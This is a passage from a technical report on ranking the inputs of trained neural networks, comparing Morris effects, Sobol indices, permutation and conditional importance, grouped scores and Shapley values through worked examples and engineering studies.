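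Because the cases are balanced in this way, simple averages can check the ranking. For each input, one can average the movement at each of its five values and see how much those averages differ. Doing this with the printed data gives:

| Input | Rank in all three networks | Highest minus lowest average (cm) | Share of variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deformation modulus of the soil | 1 | 27.1 | 56% |
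| Poisson's ratio | 2 | 21.7 | 36% |
| Soil cohesion | 3 | 4.0 | 1.6% |
| Internal friction angle | 4 | 5.0 | 2.0% |
| Surface load | 5 | 4.9 | 2.3% |

The averages match the networks' ranking for the first two places but reverse the order of the other three inputs. Each of those three explains only about as much variance as the 1.6% that all five inputs leave unexplained. A percentage perturbation measures something different from these averages, so the two rankings need not match exactly. But with effects this small, 25 cases are too few to determine the last three places, even though three networks give the same order.

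The ranking also depends on which output the engineer chooses. Cao and colleagues simulated 20 notched concrete beams, varied five material properties by the same relative amount, and trained networks to predict the force at different stages of bending. The modulus of elasticity ranked first for the force at a displacement of 0.02 mm, tensile strength for the maximum force, and fracture energy for the force at 0.15 mm. One would expect this if stiffness dominates before the beam cracks and fracture energy dominates afterwards.

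### Morris's elementary effects

In 1991 Morris proposed a method that repeats one-at-a-time changes from many starting points. From a starting point $\mathbf{x}$, the elementary effect of input $j$ is

$$E_j = \frac{f(\mathbf{x} + \Delta\mathbf{e}_j) - f(\mathbf{x})}{\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is a fixed step, often a sizeable part of the input's range. The analyst divides each range into levels, picks a random starting point on the resulting grid, and moves the inputs one after another. After $r$ repetitions, each input has $r$ elementary effects. Morris summarised them by their mean and standard deviation. *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a comparative case study* (2024) notes that Campolongo and colleagues later replaced the mean with the mean absolute effect, to stop opposite signs from cancelling.

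The example function is linear in each input when the other two are fixed, so its elementary effects equal its slopes for any step size. If the starting points follow the normal distributions, the mean effects of the three inputs are 1, 0 and 0, the mean absolute effects are 1, 1.60 and 1.60, and the standard deviations of the effects are 0, 2 and 2.

Iooss and Lemaître interpret a large standard deviation as a sign of curvature, interaction or both. Pizarroso and colleagues interpret the standard deviation of the slopes more narrowly, as a sign that the input has a nonlinear effect. The narrower interpretation would be misleading in the example, where the slope for $x_2$ varies only because $x_3$ varies. Once $x_3$ is fixed, the prediction is linear in $x_2$.

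With $d$ inputs and $r$ repetitions, the Morris method needs $r(d+1)$ predictions. Iooss and Lemaître apply it to a simple flood model with eight inputs, which compares the height of a river with that of the dyke protecting an industrial site. With five repetitions, or 45 runs, they found that three inputs had almost no effect. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) likewise presents the method as a first step that takes few runs, before an analysis that takes many more. This matters for simulators that take hours per run, but a small trained network can make thousands of predictions in a moment, so an engineer who already has one can usually go straight to the larger analysis.

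### Sobol's decomposition of the variance

Sobol's method asks how much of the variance of the prediction comes from each input. It first splits the function into a constant, terms that depend on one input, terms that depend on two, and so on:

$$f = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j) + \dots$$

Every term except the constant $f_0$ averages to zero over each of its own inputs. If the inputs are independent, this makes the terms uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of $f$. The example function is already in this form. Its two terms are $x_1$, with a variance of 1, and $2x_2x_3$, with a variance of 4, so the variance of $f$ is 5.

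Each input then gets two indices. Writing $\mathbf{x}_{\sim j}$ for all the inputs except $x_j$, they are

$$S_j = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[f\mid x_j]\right)}{\operatorname{Var}(f)} \qquad S_{Tj} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(f\mid \mathbf{x}_{\sim j})\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}$$

The first-order index $S_j$ is the share of variance that $x_j$ explains alone. The total-effect index $S_{Tj}$ also includes every interaction that involves $x_j$.

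In the example, the first-order indices are 0.2, 0 and 0. The last two are zero because fixing $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone does not change the average value of $2x_2x_3$. The total-effect indices are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, so $x_1$ ranks first by first-order index and last by total-effect index. The total-effect indices add up to 1.8 because the interaction is counted once for $x_2$ and once for $x_3$.

A similar reversal appears in the flood model of Iooss and Lemaître when the output is the cost of the dyke. In percent, the indices for the five remaining inputs are:

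| Index | Flow rate | Strickler coefficient | Downstream level | Dyke height | Bank level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-order, flood model | 35.5 | 15.9 | 18.3 | 12.5 | 3.8 |
| Total-effect, flood model | 48.2 | 25.3 | 22.9 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| First-order, fitted approximation | 38.9 | 16.8 | 18.8 | 13.9 | 3.7 |
| Total-effect, fitted approximation | 45.5 | 21.0 | 21.3 | 16.8 | 4.3 |

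The Strickler coefficient describes how easily water flows over the riverbed. It ranks third by the first-order index but second by the total-effect index because it interacts with the flow rate.

The last two rows come from a statistical approximation that Iooss and Lemaître fitted to 100 runs of the flood model. By their estimate, it explains 99% of the variance in cost, yet it puts the downstream level slightly ahead on both indices and misses the reversal. They describe the indices' errors as below 15%, but the error for the Strickler coefficient's total effect is 17%. The approximation isn't a neural network, but a network can also fit very well and still rank two inputs of similar importance in the wrong order.

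Analysts usually estimate Sobol indices from random samples, which need to be large. In *Surrogate Neural Network Model for Sensitivity Analysis and Uncertainty Quantification* (2022), a study of how lenses deform when fitted into a barrel, estimates from small samples were inaccurate and sometimes negative, which is impossible for a share of variance. The estimates stabilized beyond about 10,000 samples. The study used a network because running the original simulation that many times would have taken too long.

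Slopes are quicker to compute, and Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, describe how they limit the total-effect index. For independent normal inputs with standard deviation $\sigma_j$,

$$S_{Tj} \le \frac{\sigma_j^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\partial f/\partial x_j)^2\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}$$

In the example, the right-hand side equals the total-effect indices, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. We can therefore dismiss an input with a small mean squared slope, but a large one doesn't prove that the input matters. In the function $x_1 + 0.1\sin(100x_2)$, the root mean square slope is 1 for $x_1$ and about 7 for $x_2$, yet $x_2$ accounts for only 0.5% of the variance. An overfitted network could contain similar ripples.

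The opposite problem appears in a function that Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, use as a test:

$$y = 0.2x_1 - 5x_2 + 10x_2\,\mathbb{1}[x_3 > 0]$$

The last factor is 1 when $x_3$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the inputs run from −1 to 1. The slope for $x_3$ is zero everywhere except at the jump, so slopes computed row by row would almost certainly give it no importance. Yet its total-effect index is 0.998, practically the same as the 0.997 of $x_2$. Palar and colleagues propose measuring how widely the prediction varies as one input changes, averaged over settings of the others. This measure is 2.9 for $x_2$ and 2.5 for $x_3$, so it distinguishes two inputs whose total-effect indices are nearly equal.

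### The ranges of the inputs

All the global measures depend on the distribution of the inputs. If the standard deviation of $x_1$ is 3 rather than 1, its term has a variance of 9 and the total variance rises to 13. The total-effect indices become 0.69, 0.31 and 0.31, which puts $x_1$ first again even though the function hasn't changed. The three inputs tie when the standard deviation of $x_1$ is 2.

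Moving the centre of a distribution matters too. If $x_3$ has a mean of 1 instead of 0, then $x_2$ has an effect of its own, and the tie between $x_2$ and $x_3$ disappears. The table gives the values for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ in that order:

| Measure | Original inputs | Standard deviation of $x_1$ is 3 | Mean of $x_3$ is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slope at the mean point | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 0 |
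| Mean absolute slope | 1, 1.60, 1.60 | 1, 1.60, 1.60 | 1, 2.33, 1.60 |
| Root mean square slope | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2.83, 2 |
| First-order index | 0.20, 0, 0 | 0.69, 0, 0 | 0.11, 0.44, 0 |
| Total-effect index | 0.20, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.69, 0.31, 0.31 | 0.11, 0.89, 0.44 |

The slope for $x_1$ is always 1, however widely $x_1$ varies, so the slopes in the middle column don't change. Multiplying each root mean square slope by the input's standard deviation would give 3, 2 and 2, which would rank $x_1$ first.

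A ranking therefore depends on the index and on the assumed ranges even when the function is known exactly, so more data or a better network can't remove this dependence. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) points out that the user must specify the input distributions, and proposes testing how much the indices change when those distributions do. *Physics-Informed Sensitivity Analysis for Enhanced Structural Health Assessment* (2026), which studies a steel-concrete bridge, for example, explicitly assumes lognormal distributions for the stiffness of the concrete, the size of the connecting bolts and the stiffness of the deck connection. When engineers instead use the distribution of a compiled data table, the ranking partly reflects which specimens laboratories chose to test.

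Widening the ranges can also take a network beyond its training data. Turunen and Lipping (2023), in *Feasibility of neural network metamodels for emulation and sensitivity analysis*, trained convolutional networks to imitate a physical model of caesium moving through sand. These networks are more elaborate than the feed-forward networks discussed here. They varied four properties within narrow measured tolerances. The tolerance for the sorption coefficient, which describes how strongly the sand holds caesium, was about 3% either way. With at least 40,960 training runs, the Sobol indices of the network and the physical model nearly matched, and the sorption coefficient had the largest first-order index.

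Turunen and Lipping then widened all four ranges to 50% either way without retraining the network. In the physical model, the sorption coefficient's first-order index fell to about the same level as those of two other properties, and the fourth property's index fell to zero. The network's indices hardly changed, so they still described the network correctly but no longer matched the physical model it was supposed to imitate.

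Within these limits, the results describe the fitted function exactly. A total-effect index of 0.8 for an input means that fixing all the other inputs would leave, on average, 80% of the prediction's variance. A total-effect index of zero means that fixing the input would change practically no predictions within the stated distribution. A first-order index of zero doesn't guarantee this, as $x_2$ shows. Engineers can also use the indices to find faults in a network. For example, a network for concrete strength is probably wrong if cement has almost no total effect over a realistic range of mixes.

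### Dependent inputs

The usual variance decomposition requires independent inputs, which compiled engineering data rarely have. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the sum $x_2 + x_3$ has a variance of 3.8. Each input contributes 1, and the remaining 1.8 comes from their correlation. That 1.8 can't be assigned to either input alone, and it isn't an interaction, because the function only adds the inputs.

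Giving $x_2$ and $x_3$ the same correlation of 0.9 in the example function has a drastic effect:

| Index | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-order, independent inputs | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Total-effect, independent inputs | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| First-order, correlated inputs | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.69 |
| Total-effect, correlated inputs | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.31 |

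Both rankings reverse. The first-order indices now add up to more than 1, so they can't be separate shares of the variance. The total effect of $x_2$ is also smaller than its first-order effect, which is impossible when inputs are independent. Knowing $x_2$ reveals a lot about $x_3$, so $x_2$ explains much of the variance by itself, but $x_2$ varies little once $x_3$ is known.

*Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) warns that when inputs are dependent, the usual Sobol indices carry redundant information and may be misinterpreted. *ANOVA decomposition of conditional Gaussian processes for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2013) adds that these indices can't be used to distinguish dependence between inputs from interaction in the function.

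An analyst can avoid the arithmetic problem by sampling every input independently despite the correlation. The indices of the example function would then return to their original values, but many of the sampled points would combine a high $x_2$ with a low $x_3$, which almost never happens in the correlated data. This does no harm when the formula is known, but a fitted network has to extrapolate at such points, so its indices may depend largely on predictions that have not been checked against measurements. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) describes Sobol indices for networks alongside diabetes data whose inputs include age and number of pregnancies. Sampling these inputs independently would produce data points for very young women with many pregnancies.

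Several extensions account for dependence between inputs. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) builds a decomposition that equals the usual one when inputs are independent, but it needs specific assumptions about their joint distribution. *Data-Driven Sensitivity Indices for Models With Dependent Inputs* (2018) reviews pairs of indices in which the "full" index includes what an input shares with the others and the "uncorrelated" index excludes it. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) estimates Shapley effects, which divide the shared part among the inputs. Each extension gives a consistent answer, but they assign the shared variance differently, so the engineer still has to decide how to assign it.

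## What does shuffling an input show?

Permutation importance measures how much a trained network's error rises when one input stops carrying information. To compute it for cement, an engineer shuffles the cement column of the data, so that each mix gets the cement content of another mix, and predicts the strengths again with the same network. Breiman introduced the method in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, but it works for any predictive model. Unlike a Sobol index, it compares the predictions with the measured outputs.

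### The algorithm

1. Compute the trained network's error on a set of rows, for example the mean squared error.
2. Shuffle the values of input $j$ among the rows, leaving the other inputs and the measured outputs where they are.
3. Compute the error of the same network on the shuffled rows, and subtract the original error.
4. Repeat with several random shuffles and average the results.
5. Do the same for every other input, and rank the inputs by their averages.

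With $K$ shuffles, and $\mathbf{x}_i^{(j,k)}$ for row $i$ after shuffle $k$ of input $j$, the score is

$$I_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\left(y_i-\hat{y}(\mathbf{x}_i^{(j,k)})\right)^2-\left(y_i-\hat{y}(\mathbf{x}_i)\right)^2\right]$$

The rows can come from the training data or from held-out data. Held-out rows are usually better, because a network that has memorized its training rows may depend on an input to fit them even though that input doesn't help it predict new mixes.

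For a linear equation with coefficients $a_j$, *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows that the average score is $2a_j^2$ times the variance of the input. The 2 appears because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) shows that if the prediction is a sum of curves, one per input, the score is twice the variance of the input's curve. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) extends this to any perfect predictor. With independent inputs, the score is twice the part of the output variance that the total-effect index measures. For the function $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ from the previous section, this gives 2, 8 and 8.

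The correlation between inputs does not appear in the linear result, and Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, conclude that collinearity by itself does not change a linear model's score. But their derivation assumes that the fitted coefficients equal the true ones, and a network fitted to dependent inputs may be far from the true function where it has no data.

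### Combinations that are not in the data

Shuffling replaces an input's values without regard to the other inputs, so it creates rows that the training data never contained. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) gives the example of a density input, which is the logarithm of an image's size divided by its width times its length. Shuffling the density alone produces rows in which it no longer matches the image's size, width and length. The same happens in concrete data that list water, binder and their ratio. A mix with 180 kg of water and 400 kg of binder has a ratio of 0.45, and shuffling the ratio could change it to 0.70 without changing either weight.

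A made-up case shows how much the score can depend on such rows. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every row and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the output is exactly $x_1 + x_2$. Three formulas fit the data perfectly:

| Formula | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| $2x_1$ | 0.67 | 0 |
| $5x_1 - 3x_2$ | 4.17 | 1.50 |

As with specimen width and length, the data give no basis for choosing one formula over another, but shuffling evaluates the formulas almost entirely at points where $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ.

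Researchers disagree about whether shuffling underestimates or overestimates the importance of collinear inputs, and both can happen. *Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026) warns that it can underestimate them, because the model can get similar information from the input that wasn't shuffled. Hooker and Mentch warn that it can overestimate them. A model that splits a shared signal evenly, like the first formula, gives each input a quarter of the score that $x_1$ has in the second formula. The large opposing coefficients in the third formula inflate both scores.

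The network's random errors in regions without data should also inflate the shuffled input's apparent importance on average. Suppose that on the shuffled rows, the network's prediction equals the true function plus an error $e$ that averages zero and is unrelated to everything else. The mean squared error on those rows then rises by the average of $e^2$, which is never negative.

### Two simulations of one function

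Hooker and Mentch tested this on data with a known answer. Their ten inputs each run evenly from 0 to 1, and the output is

$$y = x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0x_6+0.5x_7+0.8x_8+1.2x_9+1.5x_{10}+\text{noise}$$

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. All the inputs are independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, which have a correlation parameter of 0 in one version and 0.9 in the other. They fitted networks with 20 hidden units, random forests and linear equations to 2,000 rows, repeated this 50 times and averaged the ranks.

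When the inputs were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them correctly. At a correlation of 0.9, the linear equations still did, but the networks and forests ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, although all five have the same coefficient. They often ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_9$ too, even though $x_9$ has a larger coefficient.

The true scores of $x_1$ to $x_5$ are tied at 0.167, so even a slight inflation puts $x_1$ and $x_2$ at the top of the tie. To overtake $x_9$, whose true score is 0.24, their scores must be inflated by about 0.07. If the score of $x_9$ is correct, the network's typical error on the shuffled rows must be about 0.27, nearly three times the noise.

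Hooker and Mentch found a likely source of such errors in a smaller experiment. They trained 100 networks on data in which $x_1$ determines the output, apart from noise, and $x_2$ is only correlated with it. The networks' predictions varied much more from one network to another in the corners where one input is high and the other low. In another version of the ten-input test, with the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ lowered to 0.8, weak correlations stopped distorting the ranks in larger samples, but strong correlations still distorted them at 5,000 rows.

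Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-input test, also with 2,000 rows and 50 repetitions. Their networks had an $R^2$ of about 0.99 on new data and a mean squared error of about 0.01, the variance of the noise, so they could hardly have predicted better. At a correlation of 0.9, plain shuffling gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ nearly the same scores as when the inputs were independent. Judged by the coefficients, these networks passed the test that the earlier ones failed.

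Borgonovo and colleagues use a different standard, however. Their true importance is conditional, so it counts only what an input adds to the others:

| | $x_1$, $x_2$ | $x_3$ to $x_5$ | $x_7$ | $x_8$ | $x_9$ | $x_{10}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| True score, correlation 0 | 0.1667 | 0.1667 | 0.0417 | 0.1067 | 0.2400 | 0.3750 |
| True conditional score, correlation 0.9 | 0.0332 | 0.1756 | 0.0438 | 0.1124 | 0.2528 | 0.3950 |

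The conditional score of $x_1$ falls by 80%, which puts it below $x_8$ and even below $x_7$, whose coefficient is half as large. (The scores of $x_3$ to $x_{10}$ should not change at all, because these inputs are independent of the rest. Their 5% rise must be an artefact of the calculation.)

By this standard, plain shuffling gives the wrong answer for $x_1$ even with an excellent network. The error comes mainly from using marginal rather than conditional replacement, not from extrapolation. The linear equation extrapolates correctly here, yet it had the same gap between its plain and conditional scores.

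The two teams may disagree about networks because they used different software and probably different training settings. Networks that agree where there are data can extrapolate differently. Hooker and Mentch also computed their scores on the training rows and reported only ranks, which exaggerate small differences between tied inputs. Neither team's result shows how a network fitted to other data would behave.

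Sample size probably matters too. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* trained 100 networks on samples of 200 rows with two nearly equal inputs and the true function $x_1 + x_2^2$. The networks were about as accurate as the noise allowed, but the reported means and spreads imply that their average permutation scores for the two inputs were about 40% and 60% above the true function's. In the most lopsided network, $x_2$ scored about 21 times as high as $x_1$. With 10,000 rows and a different function, a network's scores closely matched the true ones, while a random forest ranked two correlated inputs in the wrong order. Most engineering data sets are closer in size to 200 rows than to 10,000.

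### Inflated scores on housing data

Borgonovo and colleagues also used the Boston housing data, which have 506 rows and 13 inputs, to predict house prices. Their network had two hidden layers of seven units and an $R^2$ of 0.85 on the test rows. Plain shuffling scored highway access about 300% higher than one conditional method did and about 200% higher than another. All three methods still put highway access and the property tax rate at the top.

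A factor of four doesn't prove that the network extrapolated badly, because in the ten-input function the true marginal score of $x_1$ is five times its conditional score with no extrapolation error.

Clearer evidence comes from a linear regression with interaction terms, which Borgonovo and colleagues fitted to the same data. Its $R^2$ was 0.92, higher than the network's. The variance of the prices is about 84, so with independent inputs and an accurate model, no input could score above about 169. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large houses gave a score of 220, which fell to 0.72 with one of the conditional methods. SHAP values for this regression showed similar extrapolation. A model can therefore be accurate on test rows and still extrapolate badly on shuffled ones, because the test rows contain the same combinations of inputs as the training rows.

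### Conditional shuffling

Conditional permutation importance replaces an input's value only with values that fit the other inputs in the same row. Strobl and colleagues proposed a version for random forests in 2008. It sorts the rows into bins in which the related inputs are similar, and shuffles only within each bin. When many inputs are related, the bins must be wide to contain enough rows, so the model again has to extrapolate for some of the shuffled rows.

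Another version uses a second model and shuffles only what that model can't predict:

1. Fit a model that predicts input $j$ from the other inputs.
2. Subtract its predictions from the actual values to get the residuals.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the rows.
4. Add each shuffled residual to the prediction for its new row.
5. Compute the network's error with these new values of input $j$.

Suppose the second model predicts 320 kg of cement for one mix and 410 kg for another, and the actual amounts are 335 and 400 kg. The residuals are 15 and −10 kg. Swapping the residuals and adding them to the predictions gives 310 and 425 kg, so the first mix still has less cement than the second.

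Conditional permutation needs one extra model per input but no retraining of the network. In *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023) found that it performed consistently well with deep networks. They recommend it as a direct replacement for plain shuffling and also use it for significance tests.

The method assumes that the residuals have about the same spread everywhere. If cement is easy to predict in ordinary mixes but not in unusual ones, shuffling can assign a large residual from an unusual mix to an ordinary one. Borgonovo and colleagues show that the new values can even fall outside the range of the data.

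Their remedy is a Gaussian transformation. The analyst ranks the values of each input, replaces each with the standard normal value of the same rank, and applies the residual method to the transformed values. The analyst then converts the results back by rank, which keeps every new value within the observed range. If the transformed inputs are jointly normal, a condition called a Gaussian copula, the new rows follow the same distribution as the originals.

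With this version, the networks in the ten-input test came close to the true conditional scores, but the simulated inputs had exactly the distribution that the method assumes. Concrete mixes don't follow that distribution, because many contain no slag or fly ash and the ingredients must add up to a cubic metre.

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, prove that conditional shuffling correctly identifies inputs that add nothing to the others if either the network or the model of the inputs is valid. This guarantee does not cover the sizes of the other inputs' scores. In the housing regression, the two conditional methods gave the zoning input scores of 0.72 and 54.

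An engineer may want to know whether plain shuffling is a problem before building these extra models. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) tests for this by adding a random input that is independent of everything, then checking whether shuffling a real input moves rows further from the training data than shuffling the random one does. The distance measure uses the branches of decision trees, so the test as defined works only for random forests.

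### Retraining without the input

An engineer can avoid the impossible rows altogether by removing an input and training a new network on the rest. The importance of the input is then the rise in error from the old network to the new one. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, define it for the best possible predictors as

$$L_j = \mathbb{E}\left[(y-\mu_{-j})^2\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[(y-\mu)^2\right]$$

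where $\mu$ uses all the inputs and $\mu_{-j}$ uses all except $j$. This measures the information that only the input supplies, while shuffling measures what *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* calls model reliance.

Alternatively, the engineer can shuffle the input's values in the training data and train a new network. The input is then only noise, and a well-trained network learns to ignore it. Unlike dropping the input, shuffling it keeps the number of inputs and weights the same, which makes the new network's error easier to compare with the original's.

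Both methods assume that training works equally well each time, but differences in error between seeds can be larger than the importance of a weak input. Averaging over 20 seeds with eight inputs takes 180 training runs, 20 with the full data and 160 with one input removed or shuffled. Foote and Krizanc point out that repeated retraining can take too much computation, which is true of large models, but it is usually practical for a network with ten hidden units trained on a thousand rows.

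### Why near-duplicates get low scores

Conditional shuffling and retraining solve the extrapolation problem by scoring each input only on the information the others lack. Near-duplicates such as specimen width and length therefore both score close to zero. Hooker and Mentch call this the "compensation effect". They found it in networks, forests and linear models, and showed that in linear models the alternative methods all give about the same expected score, up to a constant factor.

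A small example makes the effect visible. Let the output be $x_1 + x_2 + 0.5x_3$, where all three inputs have a variance of 1, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.99, and $x_3$ is independent. With perfect models, the scores are:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_1$ and $x_2$ together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain shuffling | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 7.96 |
| Conditional shuffling | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 7.96 |
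| Dropping or shuffling, then retraining | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 3.98 |

The single-input scores follow from the factor $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* derives this factor for conditional shuffling. Conditional shuffling and retraining rank $x_3$ first, although $x_1$ and $x_2$ together account for nearly all of the variance. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) found that dropping an important input and retraining reduced its score even at a weaker correlation of 0.8, where the factor is 0.36.

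These low scores are useful to an engineer who is deciding which sensor to remove. But Verdinelli and Wasserman worry that readers will conclude the output doesn't depend on the input at all. Zhu and Apley, who wrote the paper on accumulated local effects, consider this underestimation as serious a problem as extrapolation, especially if someone may later vary the inputs independently, which is often the whole purpose of a model used to design new mixes.

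Several corrections exist, but each has a drawback. Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend dividing $L_j$ by the variance that input $j$ has left once the others are known. In a linear model this gives the squared coefficient, but for near-duplicates it divides one tiny number by another. They also define a "decorrelated" score, the value $L_j$ would have if the input were independent of the others. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) acknowledges that using this score widens the confidence intervals. The score also requires predictions at input combinations that are missing from the data. Borgonovo and colleagues show that, for a perfect predictor, plain shuffling measures twice this score, apart from its scaling, so the correction brings back the original problem.

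Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, instead change the training by giving more weight to rows with unusual combinations of input values, so that one input at a time becomes less correlated with the rest. Stronger weighting leaves fewer rows with much influence, which makes the predictions less accurate. If width and length are equal in every row, there are no unusual combinations to weight.

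Zhu and Apley's own measure moves an input only in small steps from real rows and adds up the changes in the prediction. In their test with 200 rows, its results varied much less between networks than those of plain shuffling. It needs no model of the inputs, but it does need some rows in which one input varies while the other stays nearly the same.

### Shuffling inputs in groups

An engineer can shuffle related inputs together, so that a specimen gets both the width and the length of some other specimen. Every pair of values then comes from a real specimen, and the score includes the information the two inputs share. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) defines such scores for groups of any size, as well as versions that drop a whole group and retrain the model.

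In the last table, shuffling $x_1$ and $x_2$ together gives the pair a score of 7.96, so it ranks above $x_3$, which scores 0.5. The two single scores don't add up to 7.96 under any of the methods. If the output were $x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3$, plain shuffling would still give $x_1$ and $x_2$ a score of 2 each, but the pair would score only 0.04, because their effects nearly cancel in every real row. Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle pairs jointly and then retrain the model.

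Joint scores also don't depend on how a model divides importance within a group. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models* (2025) generated an output from one input alone, then gave the model both that input and a second one correlated with it. When the two were perfectly correlated, each got half the importance, but the total for the pair stayed the same at every level of correlation.

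The groups have to contain all the inputs that share the information. Au and colleagues simulated three groups of ten inputs, in which the second group was a near-copy of the first, and fitted a support vector machine, another kind of flexible model. The signal behind the first two groups had twice the coefficient of the signal behind the third:

| Method | Group 1 | Group 2 (near-copy of 1) | Group 3 |
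| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint shuffling | 2.64 | 2.57 | 1.75 |
| Dropping the group and retraining | −0.01 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| Training on the group alone | 3.93 | 3.93 | 0.58 |

The last row gives the fall in error compared with always predicting the average. Dropping either of the first two groups does not raise the error, even though each is the best single source of information. Shuffling the first two groups together would raise the error of an accurate model by about 8, compared with about 2 for the third group.

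Engineers can group inputs using what they know about them, or let a clustering algorithm find inputs that vary together. Chamma, Thirion and Engemann (2023), in *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping*, combine groups with conditional shuffling, which also handles milder dependence between a group and the other inputs. They note that conditional importance isn't defined for exact duplicates, so grouping is the only option there.

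A group score doesn't rank the inputs inside the group. For width and length this loses little, because the data can't separate them. The loss is greater for the ingredients of concrete, which all depend on each other through the volume of the mix. A group that included every related ingredient could contain the whole recipe, and the engineer could then only rank the mix against age.

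## Do Shapley values settle how credit is divided among inputs?

Shuffling inputs in groups gives a fair total for each group but doesn't show how to divide that total among its inputs. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the money that players in a game earn together. The rule gives a unique answer once we specify what every subset of players would earn on its own. A trained network's inputs take the place of the players, but the value of each subset of inputs can be specified in several reasonable ways, which can lead to different rankings.

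### The definition and its axioms

Let $N$ be the set of all $p$ inputs, and let $v(S)$ be the value of a subset $S$. Suppose the inputs join one at a time in some order. In that order, the contribution of input $j$ is the change in $v$ when it joins. Its Shapley value is the average contribution over all $p!$ orders:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

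The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $j$.

Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, list the four axioms that single out this formula:

- **Efficiency:** the Shapley values add up to the value of the full set, measured from the value of the empty set.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that always contribute equally get equal values.
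- **Dummy player:** an input that never changes $v$ gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if $v$ is the sum of two games, each input's value is the sum of its values in the two games.

No other rule satisfies all four. But the axioms take $v$ as given, so they can't tell an engineer which $v$ to use.

### From single predictions to a ranking

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies the formula to one prediction at a time. It defines $v(S)$ as the average prediction when the analyst knows only the inputs in $S$. The SHAP values for a row therefore add up to that row's prediction minus the average prediction. To rank inputs globally, analysts usually average each input's absolute SHAP values over many rows.

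As with shuffling, the analyst can fill in the absent inputs marginally or conditionally.

The made-up network for cement and age from the start of the report predicts 18, 34 and 58 MPa for the three mixes, an average of 36.7. If the analyst knows only the cement content of the old, high-cement mix, the marginal version averages the network's predictions over the ages of all three mixes. Those predictions are 34, 34 and 58, so the average is 42. If the analyst knows only the age, the average is 51.3. Cement therefore contributes 5.3 if it joins first (42 − 36.7) and 6.7 if it joins second (58 − 51.3), and its SHAP value is the average of the two, 6.0. Age gets the remaining 15.3.

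| Mix | Cement, marginal | Age, marginal | Cement, conditional | Age, conditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little cement, young | −11.3 | −7.3 | −13.3 | −5.3 |
| Much cement, young | 5.3 | −8.0 | 8.7 | −11.3 |
| Much cement, old | 6.0 | 15.3 | 4.7 | 16.7 |
| Average absolute value | 7.6 | 10.2 | 8.9 | 11.1 |

Both versions rank age first. They differ because the marginal version also evaluates an old mix with little cement, which isn't among the three mixes.

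### Dividing variance between correlated inputs

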